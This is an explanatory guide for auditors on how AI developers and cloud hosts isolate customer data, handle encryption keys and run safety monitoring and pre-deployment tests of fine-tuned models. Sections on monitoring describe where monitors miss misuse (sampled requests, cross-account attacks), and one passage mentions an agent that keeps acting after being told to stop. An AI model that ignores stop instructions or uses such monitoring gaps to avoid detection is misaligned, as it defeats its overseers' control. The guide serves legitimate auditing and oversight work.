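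Not every government deployment works this way. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic's *Claude for government* states that the company's own API is not authorised under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and directs customers who need that authorisation to Bedrock or Vertex AI. An auditor who knows only that a customer is a government body therefore can't tell which company runs the model.

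A private company can put a model beyond its developer's reach if the model is open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. If the insurer downloads such a model and fine-tunes it on its own servers, the developer may not know that the deployment exists, and only the insurer can give an auditor access to it.

### What "isolated" means and how to check it

A provider that calls a model "isolated" may mean that it has separated the model from other customers, from the developer or from the host's own administrators. Evidence of one kind of separation does not establish the others.

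| Claim | What architecture documents should show | What access logs should show | What an independent security report should cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other customers cannot reach the model or its data | How the host ties each model, file and log to one customer | Attempts from other accounts, and whether the system refused them | Tests of the controls between customers |
| The developer cannot reach them | Who owns the accounts, and every connection to the developer's systems | Everyone who entered the accounts, and any transfers out of them | Checks on who holds credentials |
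| The host's administrators cannot reach them | Every route that support, operations or review staff could use | Each staff access, with its reason and approver | Tests of how the host grants and withdraws staff access |

Bedrock's deployment accounts show why the claims need separate evidence. AWS has one account per developer in each region, so requests from many customers go to the same account for Anthropic's models. This structure supports the claim that Anthropic is shut out, but it doesn't show how AWS keeps the insurer's data apart from another customer's. AWS's own team operates the account.

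Microsoft is more explicit about staff access. Authorised employees can read prompts that its monitoring system flags. They look up individual requests by number, use secured workstations and need temporary approval from a team manager. This approval procedure should leave records that an auditor can request. Microsoft keeps the prompts "logically separated" by customer, which means that software rules separate them but they may share machines. Encryption keys that the customer controls may further restrict what a host's staff can read, depending on when the system decrypts the data.

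A customer that Microsoft has approved to switch off this storage can prove that it is off. In the Azure portal, the customer opens the Overview page of its Foundry resource and clicks "JSON view". The Capabilities list there will include the attribute "ContentLogging" with the value "false". Microsoft displays the attribute only when storage for abuse monitoring is off, so an auditor who can't find it should assume that storage is on. The setting does not cover files or conversation threads that the customer has chosen to store.

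The insurer can use CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, to record activity in its own AWS account. But the deployment accounts belong to the Bedrock team, so only AWS can show who has entered them. Even a complete log with no visits by Anthropic staff would not show that they were unable to enter. For that, AWS would have to produce the list of people and systems with permission to enter, ideally checked by an independent assessor.

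An auditor should take similar care with security certifications. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* lists FedRAMP High and SOC, a family of reports in which outside accountants assess a company's controls. An auditor cannot learn from these names which controls the assessors tested, over what period or with what exceptions, and so should ask for the reports. The certification also may not cover the customer's model. In GovCloud, the AWS regions for US government work, for example, AWS authorises each Claude model separately.

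On the same marketing page, as it stood on 10 August 2026, AWS promised a tuning customer "a private copy" of the model and said it kept the data "separate and secure", but did not say whether its own administrators could reach either. AWS also said that Bedrock never shares customers' data with model providers. Yet its service terms at the time still contained the clause, deleted on 2 September, that provided for transfers to Anthropic. An auditor who relied on the marketing page would not have known to ask whether AWS had made any such transfers.

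## Checking what customer-managed encryption keys keep out

A customer-managed encryption key (CMEK) is a key whose use the customer controls and can withdraw. Until an insurer withdraws its key, the provider's software has standing permission to decrypt whatever the key protects, and mainly the provider's own rules and its agreement with the insurer limit who sees the result. If the insurer tells an auditor that the provider can't read its data, that is true only after the insurer has withdrawn the key.

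### Two layers of encryption

A data key encrypts the stored files or model weights, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays in the customer's key management service (KMS), which encrypts and decrypts the data key on request without releasing the master key.

In Enterprise Key Management, OpenAI's version (2 December 2026), the process works like this:

1. OpenAI generates a data key and sends it to the insurer's key service, which returns an encrypted copy.
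2. OpenAI encrypts the insurer's file with the data key and stores the encrypted data key alongside the file.
3. To open the file, OpenAI sends the encrypted data key to the key service and asks for it to be decrypted.
4. The key service returns the usable data key, and OpenAI decrypts the file.

OpenAI never receives the master key, but it has the file in readable form each time step 4 succeeds. It keeps usable data keys in memory and checks them with the customer's key service every hour, rather than repeating step 3 for every read. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* (24 July 2026) explains that repeating the step each time would be slow and costly, and that an outage of the key service would then stop everything.

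Customers can also rotate a master key, which generates new key material for new data. Old data stays readable, so rotation doesn't withdraw access. If an insurer says it "changed the key in March", the auditor should ask whether it rotated the key or revoked it.

### One fine-tuned model, from storage to an answer

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure cloud and protects it with a key in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's key service.

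1. **Training.** Azure stores the insurer's example claims in encrypted form. It has to decrypt them to train on them, and the new weights are unencrypted in the memory of the training machines.
2. **Storage.** Azure encrypts the finished weights and writes them to disk. While the model is not in use, reading this copy requires the insurer's key.
3. **Loading.** When the insurer deploys the model, Azure asks Key Vault to unlock the data key, decrypts the weights and loads them into memory. The weights now exist unencrypted. Microsoft itself limits its promise to models "not deployed for inferencing", meaning models that aren't running (1 May 2026).
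4. **Answering.** A claims handler's question travels over the network encrypted. The machine decrypts it and computes an answer, so the question, the weights and the answer are all unencrypted in memory.
5. **Saving.** If the insurer uses a feature that stores conversations, Azure encrypts the text before writing it to disk. The weights stay in memory for the next question.

The key protects data at rest (in storage) but not data in use, because the machine that runs the model must be able to read both the model and the prompt. Someone who controlled that machine could in principle copy the question at step 4 without making another request to Key Vault. Some hardware, such as the secure enclave that Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried, can also protect data during processing.

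### What each product's key covers

| Product | Covered by the customer's key | Not covered, or worth asking about |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Enterprise Key Management | ChatGPT Enterprise conversations and custom GPTs; API batch files, stored responses and fine-tuned models | Ask about abuse monitoring logs and backups |
| Anthropic customer-managed keys (June 2026) | Messages and attachments, uploaded files, batches, agent sessions, backups | Not covered: caches, data kept for less than 24 hours, activity and audit logs |
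| Azure keys for OpenAI's models | Training files, stored conversations, fine-tuned models that aren't running | Some preview features may not be covered; ask about prompts kept for abuse monitoring, and backups |
| Amazon Bedrock keys | Fine-tuning jobs, the resulting models, agents | Ask about prompts kept for safety review, and backups |

The OpenAI entry comes from the company's *EKM KMS key lifecycle*, which lists what customers lose when they revoke a key. The Bedrock entry comes from AWS's *Data encryption*.

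The entry for Anthropic is based on the June 2026 version of its *Customer-managed encryption keys*. By 30 November, Anthropic was telling customers that coverage depended on the product, so an auditor should ask for the current list of covered products. A customer's key protects only data written after the key takes effect. Older conversations and files stay under Anthropic's own key.

On Anthropic's own platform, a workspace with a customer's key must retain data, so it can't also have ZDR. An auditor may prefer the key to ZDR, because Anthropic could then decrypt stored conversations for the audit if the insurer agreed. On OpenAI's platform, the key can protect fine-tuned models and batch files, which OpenAI stores even for ZDR customers.

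The customer may also be able to turn the protection off. An Azure customer can return to Microsoft-managed keys by changing a setting, so the auditor should check which keys are in use now. OpenAI and Anthropic don't let customers detach a key from an existing workspace.

### Who can use the key

An insurer that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic can keep its master key with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so one company stores the data and another runs the key service. OpenAI also accepts a master key that the customer stores outside its cloud provider. On Azure, Microsoft stores the data and also runs the key service, because it requires customers to use its own Key Vault. The insurer still decides which requests the key service should accept, but it depends on Microsoft to enforce those decisions against Microsoft's own staff and software.

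The key's access policy lists the identities that may request decryption. For a key in AWS, Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* tells the customer to allow one identity, `anthropic-cmek-client-us`, and only for requests that include the customer's organisation ID. The customer can restrict access further, to particular workspaces. OpenAI uses an identity called `EnterpriseKeyManagement` and recommends a similar check. An auditor should compare the full identifiers in the insurer's key policy with those the developer publishes, because Anthropic warns that allowing a spoofed identity could expose the data.

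On Bedrock, the auditor should also ask for the list of grants, since reading only the key policy could miss them. Grants are separate permissions that let Bedrock use the key for a model, and Bedrock can pass limited versions of them to background jobs. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, the main grants have a long lifespan.

All of these identities belong to software, not people. Anthropic's request to the key service looks the same whether Anthropic is continuing a conversation or showing it to a human reviewer. The policy can therefore show that only Anthropic's service may use the key, but not which of Anthropic's staff can read the decrypted text.

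### What the logs record

The insurer's cloud provider can log each request to the key service. OpenAI tells customers to expect far fewer of these requests than messages, because it keeps data keys in memory and reuses them. The AWS Security Blog describes a more extreme case, a storage volume that could run for years without any key activity because the server decrypted the data key once and kept it. A key log with few or no requests is therefore weak evidence that nobody read the data.

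There may also be no log, because Google Cloud leaves the relevant logs off by default, according to Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with Google Cloud KMS*. On Azure, the customer has to create a diagnostic setting first. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with Azure Key Vault* warns that without one, Anthropic's use of the key leaves "no audit trail". On AWS, each time someone checks a key from Anthropic's settings, the log gains four access-denied errors, which an auditor could mistake for an attempted break-in.

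Anthropic offers a second log that records when its staff view customer content. According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency* (22 November 2026), each entry gives the time, the team, a reason and the message's ID, but not the employee's name. An entry can take two business days to arrive. The insurer has to save message IDs in its own system, or it won't know which conversation the employee opened.

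This log covers less than the key does. It includes prompts and responses sent through the Messages API, but not uploaded files or batch jobs, though both were on the June list of data the key protects. If the insurer uploads a file of old claims and the log stays empty, Anthropic staff could still have opened the file. The log also leaves out automated processing, so Anthropic's safety classifiers can read every prompt without creating an entry.

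Anthropic is testing a signed, append-only version of the log. The insurer can check it independently, which should expose any later deletion or alteration. But this check wouldn't reveal a view that was never logged, so the insurer relies on Anthropic's statement that its internal tools record every view. An independent assessor would need to test those tools.

### Withdrawing the key on day 10

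Suppose the insurer uses Claude Fable 5 through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. The model requires 30-day retention, and the insurer attached a key held in AWS before anyone used the assistant.

On day 0, Anthropic stores two conversations encrypted with an insurer's key. In one, a claims handler asks about a burst pipe. In the other, someone with a stolen login asks for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's systems flag the second, and a reviewer decides that Anthropic needs it for an investigation. On day 6, Anthropic re-encrypts that conversation under a key other than the insurer's, which it says it does in rare cases. The insurer later receives a notice.

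At noon on day 10, the insurer disables its key. Anthropic may still have usable data keys in memory for about an hour. After that:

| Party | Can still read | Cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Customer (the insurer) | Copies saved in its own software, its key log, Anthropic's notices | Anthropic's stored copy of the burst-pipe conversation |
| Host (AWS) | Login, billing and key-use records | The stored burst-pipe conversation, provided AWS enforces the insurer's key settings |
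| Developer (Anthropic) | The cyberattack conversation, activity and audit logs | The burst-pipe conversation |
| Auditor | Whatever the others can read and agree to share | The burst-pipe conversation, unless the insurer saved a copy |

Anthropic keeps the encrypted burst-pipe conversation for another 20 days, until its scheduled deletion on day 30, but cannot open it. The flagged conversation falls under Anthropic's two-year exception instead. If the insurer had attached its key on day 3, both conversations would have stayed under Anthropic's own key, and withdrawing the insurer's key would not have affected either.

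If the insurer had used Bedrock, AWS would have the two retained conversations and Anthropic would have neither. The auditor would need to ask AWS whether the insurer's key covers prompts kept for safety review. If it doesn't, AWS could still read both conversations on day 11.

The insurer may be able to reverse its decision. AWS's *Enable and disable keys* says disabling a key is temporary and easily undone, while deleting one normally makes the data unrecoverable. Anthropic's June documentation warned that even disabling a key would make the data permanently inaccessible. The November version says only that Anthropic can't recover the data if the customer deletes the key. An auditor who needs the burst-pipe conversation should ask the insurer not to delete the key and ask Anthropic, well before day 30, whether re-enabling it would work. It would be safer for the insurer to export the conversation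 before withdrawing the key.

Some fine-tuned models keep working after the customer withdraws the key. On OpenAI's platform, the customer can no longer use them once the keys in memory expire. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest*, a customer on Azure can't redeploy a stored model, but a model that is already running keeps answering until someone deletes the deployment. That page still carries a notice about Microsoft's plans for 2024 and may be out of date, so the auditor should confirm with Microsoft that Azure still works this way. If it still does, an auditor could question the insurer's assistant after the withdrawal, even though the auditor couldn't reach its training files.

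AWS states that Bedrock can't access a custom model once the customer removes Bedrock's permission to use the key. The auditor should ask how soon this stops a copy of the model that is already running. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that, elsewhere in AWS, disabling a key has no immediate effect on a disk that a server is already using.

The insurer can test revoking its key without risking real claims. OpenAI advises customers to test this in a sandbox, because a customer that permanently revokes a key cannot recover the old data by attaching a new one. The insurer could create a separate project with its own key, fine-tune a small model on invented claims if its account still allows fine-tuning, and save a few responses. It would then revoke the key, wait an hour, and try to use the model and retrieve the responses while the auditor watched. If both attempts failed,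 the auditor would know that the key blocks the customer's normal route to the data. The auditor would still need evidence about OpenAI's logs and backups to rule out other copies there.

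## Judging what safety monitoring lets the developer see

A customer's encryption key does not stop the provider's safety software from reading prompts, which it has to do to find misuse. For customers with zero data retention (ZDR), that software used to check each request separately. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI introduced systems that compare requests over days or weeks, which requires someone to store those requests. An auditor needs to know who stores the text, whose software reads it and what reaches the developer's staff.

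### Misuse that shows only across many requests

Suppose someone steals a login to the insurer's assistant and uses it to prepare a cyberattack. An OpenAI representative said in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that requests that look like research one at a time can look like an attempted attack when read together. Software that discards each request after answering it can't compare them.

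Anthropic gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that it can detect only by looking across many requests. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a case from the company's September threat report in which attackers targeted about 50 organisations, divided the work among several AI agents, and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

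Sometimes the model is at fault rather than the user. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. A monitor that checks only the latest action misses the earlier instruction to stop.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. The designers can choose who keeps that information and in what form.

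### How the terms changed between June and November 2026

On 9 June Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class, on every platform that offers them. The rule covered Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards. The rule overrode ZDR for these models. In Microsoft Foundry, a ZDR customer had to set up a separate Azure subscription to use them.

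Anthropic said that, by default, none of its staff could read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as when automated systems flagged one, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. The barrier to staff access was therefore contractual. On Google Cloud, as on Amazon Bedrock today, the retained data stays with the cloud host.

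In a report quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular with customers and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Its willingness to accept those risks suggests that it took the safety reasons seriously, but doesn't prove that the reasons were right.

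Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, acknowledges that many of the companies Anthropic consulted, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention.

The rule also deterred an outside evaluator, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests and keeps some of the tasks private. ARC Prize requires a ZDR agreement with every provider whose models it tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the private questions, and it offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. In July it tested Claude Opus 5, which is not on Anthropic's list of models that require retention, and published the scores in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize may have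 later dropped its refusal to test Fable 5, since a headline in The Decoder compares the two models' results on the benchmark. An auditor who wants to test one of Anthropic's most capable models should agree beforehand on how long the company, or its cloud host, will keep the test questions.

OpenAI did not adopt Anthropic's June retention policy. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests while the customer keeps the text. Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that the June policy would still apply to non-enterprise subscribers.

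Both systems had reached some customers by December. OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September, and Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November. But *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt, reported on 28 November that only a small group of companies could use OpenAI's system and that OpenAI had set no date for a wider launch. An auditor should therefore ask whether a customer uses one of these systems.

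Some customers have neither EFS nor 30-day retention. Anthropic's terms of 24 November let eligible customers use ZDR with Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for internal business applications until they move to EFS, though Anthropic may change or withdraw this option. Its classifiers still check each request on arrival, but it has no 30-day record of these customers' prompts to search for patterns. Anthropic introduced that record because it considered checking requests one at a time insufficient for these models, so an auditor should ask how many customers have the exception and when it ends.

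### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose the insurer runs its assistant on Bedrock and has turned on EFS with its own storage and keys. Press reports of the November beta describe the process as follows:

1. **Storage.** The insurer provides storage in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs.
2. **Recording.** When a claims handler uses the assistant, the system writes an encrypted record to that storage. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning. The insurer has to keep it for 30 days.
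3. **Scanning.** Anthropic's software, which the cloud service runs, carries out occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, described the scans to Business Standard.
4. **Alerting.** If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. This lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but leaves out the prompts and responses.
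5. **Review.** The insurer's security team looks into the case and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also gets an alert and some monitoring metadata, but cannot open the text.

The fifth step may be difficult because, according to Exame, the customer's own staff can't directly read the encrypted safety records. To find out what a flagged conversation contained, the insurer would probably need a readable copy in its own software. Without one, it could receive an alert about a conversation that none of its staff can read. An auditor should check whether the insurer keeps such copies before accepting that "the customer investigates every alert".

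In its September announcement, Anthropic made customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separate options that the customer has to turn on individually. A customer that says it "has EFS" may not have all three, so the auditor should ask for the settings. The announcement also says that EFS requires no human review by Anthropic, which is weaker than saying that Anthropic's staff can't review anything.

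EFS also has limited coverage. On Claude Platform, it covers requests through the Messages API but not uploaded files, batch results or Managed Agents sessions, which Anthropic still stores under its ordinary terms. As of November, Anthropic did not yet offer EFS in Foundry.

### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's system also stores records with the customer, but not of every conversation. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, summarises OpenAI's setup guide as of 30 September. The system saves a prompt and response if a safety classifier refers them for further checks or if they are included in a sample. It encrypts them and writes them to the customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and each record's location, but no copy.

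When the system detects a risk, OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to send OpenAI the underlying text, for example to appeal a decision to restrict its account.

Because the system saves only some requests, it may miss a pattern that EFS would catch. If the first 20 requests in an attack look harmless and none falls into the sample, the customer's storage won't contain them when the 21st raises suspicion. Sampling also means that the insurer's storage holds less of its claimants' data. An auditor should ask OpenAI what share of requests the system samples, because sampling one request in ten gives much more assurance than sampling one in 10,000.

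The auditor should also check whether the customer has turned on customer-managed keys. According to Convective, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record once they are on. This suggests that OpenAI's key might be enough when they are off, even though the record is in the customer's storage.

OpenAI also lets a customer's software look up an alert by its ID. Each alert has nine fields, including its creation time and error type, according to OpenAI's API reference of 5 September. The reference includes no command for listing all alerts, so a customer that wants to count its alerts for an auditor should save each one as it arrives.

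### OpenAI's two fallbacks

When OpenAI makes a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, one of two arrangements in its terms of 6 November applies.

Under Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. For the Responses API, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. OpenAI rules out human review unless the law requires it.

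**Safety Retention** applies to customers when OpenAI considers monitoring their use reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may store content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read it. Neither requires a legal demand. Unflagged content stays under the customer's previous terms.

If the insurer moved to Private Retention, no one would normally see a false alarm about a fraud investigation. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI's staff could read the investigator's prompt.

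The legal exception in Private Retention raises the question of whether OpenAI can decrypt the logs without the customer. In August, OpenAI said it was developing an option to store content on its own infrastructure under keys that the customer controls, with no copy available to OpenAI's staff. If Private Retention works that way, staff would need the customer's help to read anything, even under a court order. If OpenAI can decrypt the logs itself, only its own rules keep its staff from reading them. An auditor should ask for Appendix A of OpenAI's technical white paper, which OpenAI cites for more detail, and for the key settings on the customer's account.

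### Who holds the text and who can read it

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who holds the keys | What software reads | What can reach the developer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ZDR, including temporary ZDR for Fable | Nobody after the request, with exceptions | No stored text to unlock | Each request as it arrives | Classifier results |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention on its own platform | Anthropic | Anthropic, or the customer if it adds a key | 30 days of requests | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers |
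| EFS with all three options on | Customer | Customer | 30 days of requests | Alerts and metadata |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer | OpenAI, plus the customer if it adds a key | Each request, then the flagged or sampled ones together | Category and severity of alerts |
| OpenAI Private Retention | OpenAI | Ask: OpenAI, the customer or both | Flagged or sampled requests | Alerts; text only if the law requires it |
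| OpenAI Safety Retention | OpenAI | Ask; OpenAI's staff can read flagged text | Each request, with flagged text kept | Flagged text |

The exception for suspected child abuse images applies under all the OpenAI arrangements.

An auditor working through the developer would find the most text under Anthropic's 30-day retention, which gave Anthropic a month of prompts from organisations that had previously left it almost none. Anthropic kept those prompts for its own safety work and did not promise to show them to outsiders. EFS moves them to the customer. As customers adopt it, Anthropic will have less to show an auditor about how they use its most capable models, and the auditor will have to ask the customers.

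### When staff cannot look but software can

OpenAI's main promise is that its personnel cannot see customer content. Convective points out that this promise is about people, and that automated systems still process the text. The same is true of Anthropic's system. Turow says that Anthropic can't access the data behind an alert, by which he means that the company doesn't receive it, but software that Anthropic wrote still reads it.

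The difference matters because the developer decides what its software looks for and sends back. Today the software might report "cyber, high severity". After an update it could also report the name of the file involved, or a summary of the conversation. The customer's keys wouldn't prevent this, since the software already has permission to use them. The customer would be relying on whoever approves updates and watches what leaves the system.

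Tetali, the engineer who leads this work at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and remote attestation, in which a machine proves cryptographically which software it is running, can give stronger guarantees than a policy alone. He acknowledges that software updates, appeals, incidents and whom to trust are still unsolved problems.

An auditor can investigate this without reading any customer data, by asking:

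- who can change the monitoring software, and whether anyone outside the developer reviews the changes
- whether the customer or the cloud host can inspect everything the software sends to the developer
- whether the software can run without the customer's key, and what happens to monitoring when the customer withdraws it
- which version ran during the period the audit covers, and how the developer can prove it

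The barrier to the developer is largely technical if the cloud host runs the monitoring software, blocks everything except a fixed set of alert fields, and lets an outsider test the block. If the developer runs the software and can change the fields at will, the barrier depends mostly on the developer keeping its promise.

In late November, OpenAI was still testing a further protection, Private Inference, in closed alpha. It would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its models process them. Any safety check would then have to run inside the protected environment, so an auditor would still need to know what that check reports.

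### Does the developer need to hold the data?

The developers are right that some misuse can only be found by looking across multiple requests. The insurer benefits from this monitoring too, since an attacker may be using its stolen login. But neither company's announcement includes the number of attacks that monitoring over time has caught and single-request checks missed. An auditor should ask for that number, because without it nobody outside the companies can tell how much the stored data improves safety.

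The customers' objections are also strong. Anthropic reports that many of them work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They have their own staff trained and cleared to see this material. Adding another company that stores such data can require them to notify all their own customers and change contracts. For example, an insurer that has promised claimants to keep medical records within a named list of companies would break that promise if it accepted 30-day retention at Anthropic without updating the list.

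Whether a record is needed and who should hold it are separate questions. Anthropic argued in June that it had to retain the data, but by September it had designed a system in which the customer could do so, a concession that supports the customers' side of the argument. Eight members of a banking-sector security group, the Analysis and Resilience Center, helped define the conditions. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the group's president lists the questions they dealt with: who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. Wells Fargo, in a statement Anthropic published, approved of keeping the logs itself while Anthropic runs the detection. The statements in Anthropic's announcement come from companies it chose to feature, many of which helped design the system. They show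 that some regulated firms accept software reading their data, but not that all would.

Gogia told CBINEWS that ZDR shifts the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. A large bank has a security team that can investigate alerts, but a small firm might leave them unread. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

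It is also unclear how well the new systems can follow an attacker who uses accounts at several companies. Both developers say they want to detect activity across accounts, but when each customer stores its own records under its own keys, software scanning the insurer's storage can't automatically compare those records with a bank's. The developer could compare alerts from both companies, but it might miss a pattern too faint to trigger an alert at either. Neither announcement explains how the systems deal with this.

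### What alert counts can tell an auditor

A developer may be able to give an auditor alert counts by category, and perhaps by severity and month, without revealing any customer's prompts. These counts measure suspected misuse and depend on the monitor as much as on the users.

Suppose the insurer's assistant handles 100,000 conversations in a month, and 20 of them involve serious misuse. The monitor catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. (These figures are invented.)

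- Correct alerts: 20 × 0.8 = 16
- False alerts: 99,980 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- Total: about 116, of which about 14% are correct

A second company with the same traffic and no misuse would get about 100 alerts. An auditor comparing the totals, 116 and 100, would see little difference between a company with 20 cases of serious misuse and one with none.

The auditor therefore needs more than the total. Dividing the total by the number of conversations monitored gives a rate. If the developer has tested the monitor on known examples of misuse, the results show how much it misses. Customers' reviews of alerts show how many were correct. Safety Cases in EFS have a status, so the insurer may be able to report how many it confirmed and dismissed. But the insurer has an interest in dismissing embarrassing cases, so the auditor should ask to see a few dismissed cases, with claimants' details removed.

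A count of zero could mean that no one misused the assistant, that the monitor missed the misuse, or that the monitor wasn't working. The auditor should at least confirm that the system has been writing records to the customer's storage and that no rule deletes them early. The auditor could also ask whether the developer offers a harmless way to trigger a test alert.

Even accurate counts are weak evidence of how the adapted model behaves. The monitors check for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen logins. If fine-tuning made the insurer's assistant more likely to reject valid claims or disclose one claimant's details to another, the monitor might never raise an alert. A model that has lost its safety training could also go months without triggering an alert because no one has asked it for anything dangerous.

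Alerts about agents that exceed their instructions are more useful, because they concern what the model did. Exame reports that EFS looks for these cases as well as deliberate misuse. If such alerts rose from 2 to 15 a month with no change in traffic after the insurer connected its assistant to a payments system, the auditor would have good reason to test that connection. But the insurer might also have changed the assistant's instructions that month, or Anthropic might have updated the monitor, so the auditor would need the dates of all three changes before deciding what to test.

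## Testing a fine-tuned model automatically, without people seeing customer data

A company that has agreed not to read a customer's data can still test the customer's model with its own questions. If software scores the answers, no person has to see the customer's training examples or conversations. Microsoft and OpenAI test fine-tuned models this way before customers can use them. These tests can find a weakness before anyone misuses the model, while safety monitoring produces alerts only once someone does.

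### Microsoft's checks before and after training

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes GPT-4o on Azure. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the process works like this:

1. **Screening.** Before training starts, software checks the insurer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the insurer gets a message naming the categories.
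2. **Training.** If the examples pass, Azure trains the model on them.
3. **Testing.** Azure simulates conversations with the new model and measures how often it produces harmful content in the same four categories.
4. **Decision.** If the rate is too high, the insurer can't deploy the model. It gets another message naming the failed categories, and can revise its data and try again.

The test runs in a private workspace dedicated to the customer, in the same geography as the customer's Azure resource. Microsoft sets the thresholds, and customers can't change them, even if they have configured their own content filters. Microsoft doesn't store training data for the purpose of the test, and the only result it keeps is "deployable" or "not deployable". Its terms of 1 May 2026 still describe the stored result that way.

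The insurer therefore learns more than Microsoft keeps. If its model failed for self-harm in March and passed in April, the insurer would have a message naming self-harm, but Microsoft's record might show only a failure and then a pass. An auditor who wants to know why the model failed should ask the insurer for its messages. Microsoft's description of the process doesn't mention sending the result to OpenAI, so an auditor who works through OpenAI would probably have to ask Microsoft or the insurer for it.

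Screening can also block data that the customer considers harmless. In the forum thread *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, an Azure customer said they had removed the conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, but the rest still failed Microsoft's screening. The data included dialogue from films and television, and the customer complained that Microsoft didn't identify the problem rows. An insurer that trains a model on injury claims could have the same trouble with descriptions of accidents. This is only one complaint, but it suggests that data that passes one company's check may fail the other's.

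### Which models Microsoft tests now

Microsoft's undated description of the test names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, but customers can now fine-tune other models. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* also listed three sizes of GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o4-mini and four open models: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b. At the end of that month, Microsoft announced that reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 was generally available, with restricted access.

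The test probably covers the newer OpenAI models that customers tune through Azure. Customers can pause training jobs only for OpenAI models, and Microsoft lets them deploy the partly trained model only after safety evaluations. There is less evidence about the open models, so an auditor should ask Microsoft to confirm in writing that it tests the exact base model the insurer used.

In a note on its evaluation tools, Microsoft states that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, including Anthropic's, so a model's presence in Microsoft's catalogue does not show that Microsoft has tested it.

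Most new test results for fine-tuned OpenAI models may soon come from Azure, because OpenAI is closing fine-tuning on its own platform. In February, Microsoft announced that current customers could keep training gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini in Foundry (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

### OpenAI's checks on its own platform

OpenAI tests for a wider range of harms. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, it assesses each tuned model in 13 categories after training and blocks deployment if too many answers fail in any one category.

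| | Microsoft, for models tuned on Azure | OpenAI, for models tuned on its own platform |
|---|---|---|
| Harms tested | Violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, self-harm | 13 categories covering those subjects as well as illegal acts, harassment, propaganda, sensitive data and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies |
| Who sets the thresholds | Microsoft | OpenAI, separately for each category |
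| What the customer learns | Which categories failed | Results in the record of the fine-tuning job |
| What the company keeps | "Deployable" or "not deployable" | The job record, until the customer deletes it |

Neither company gives its thresholds in these guides, which makes a pass hard to interpret. On a 300-question test, for example, a model could pass with up to 3 harmful answers under a 1% threshold, or up to 30 under a 10% threshold. An auditor should ask for the number of questions and the threshold along with the result.

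In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company was testing "all fine-tuned models". By November, OpenAI had removed that wording and linked to separate guidance on fine-tuning. It may have been tidying the page, but an auditor should ask whether the June statement still holds before relying on it.

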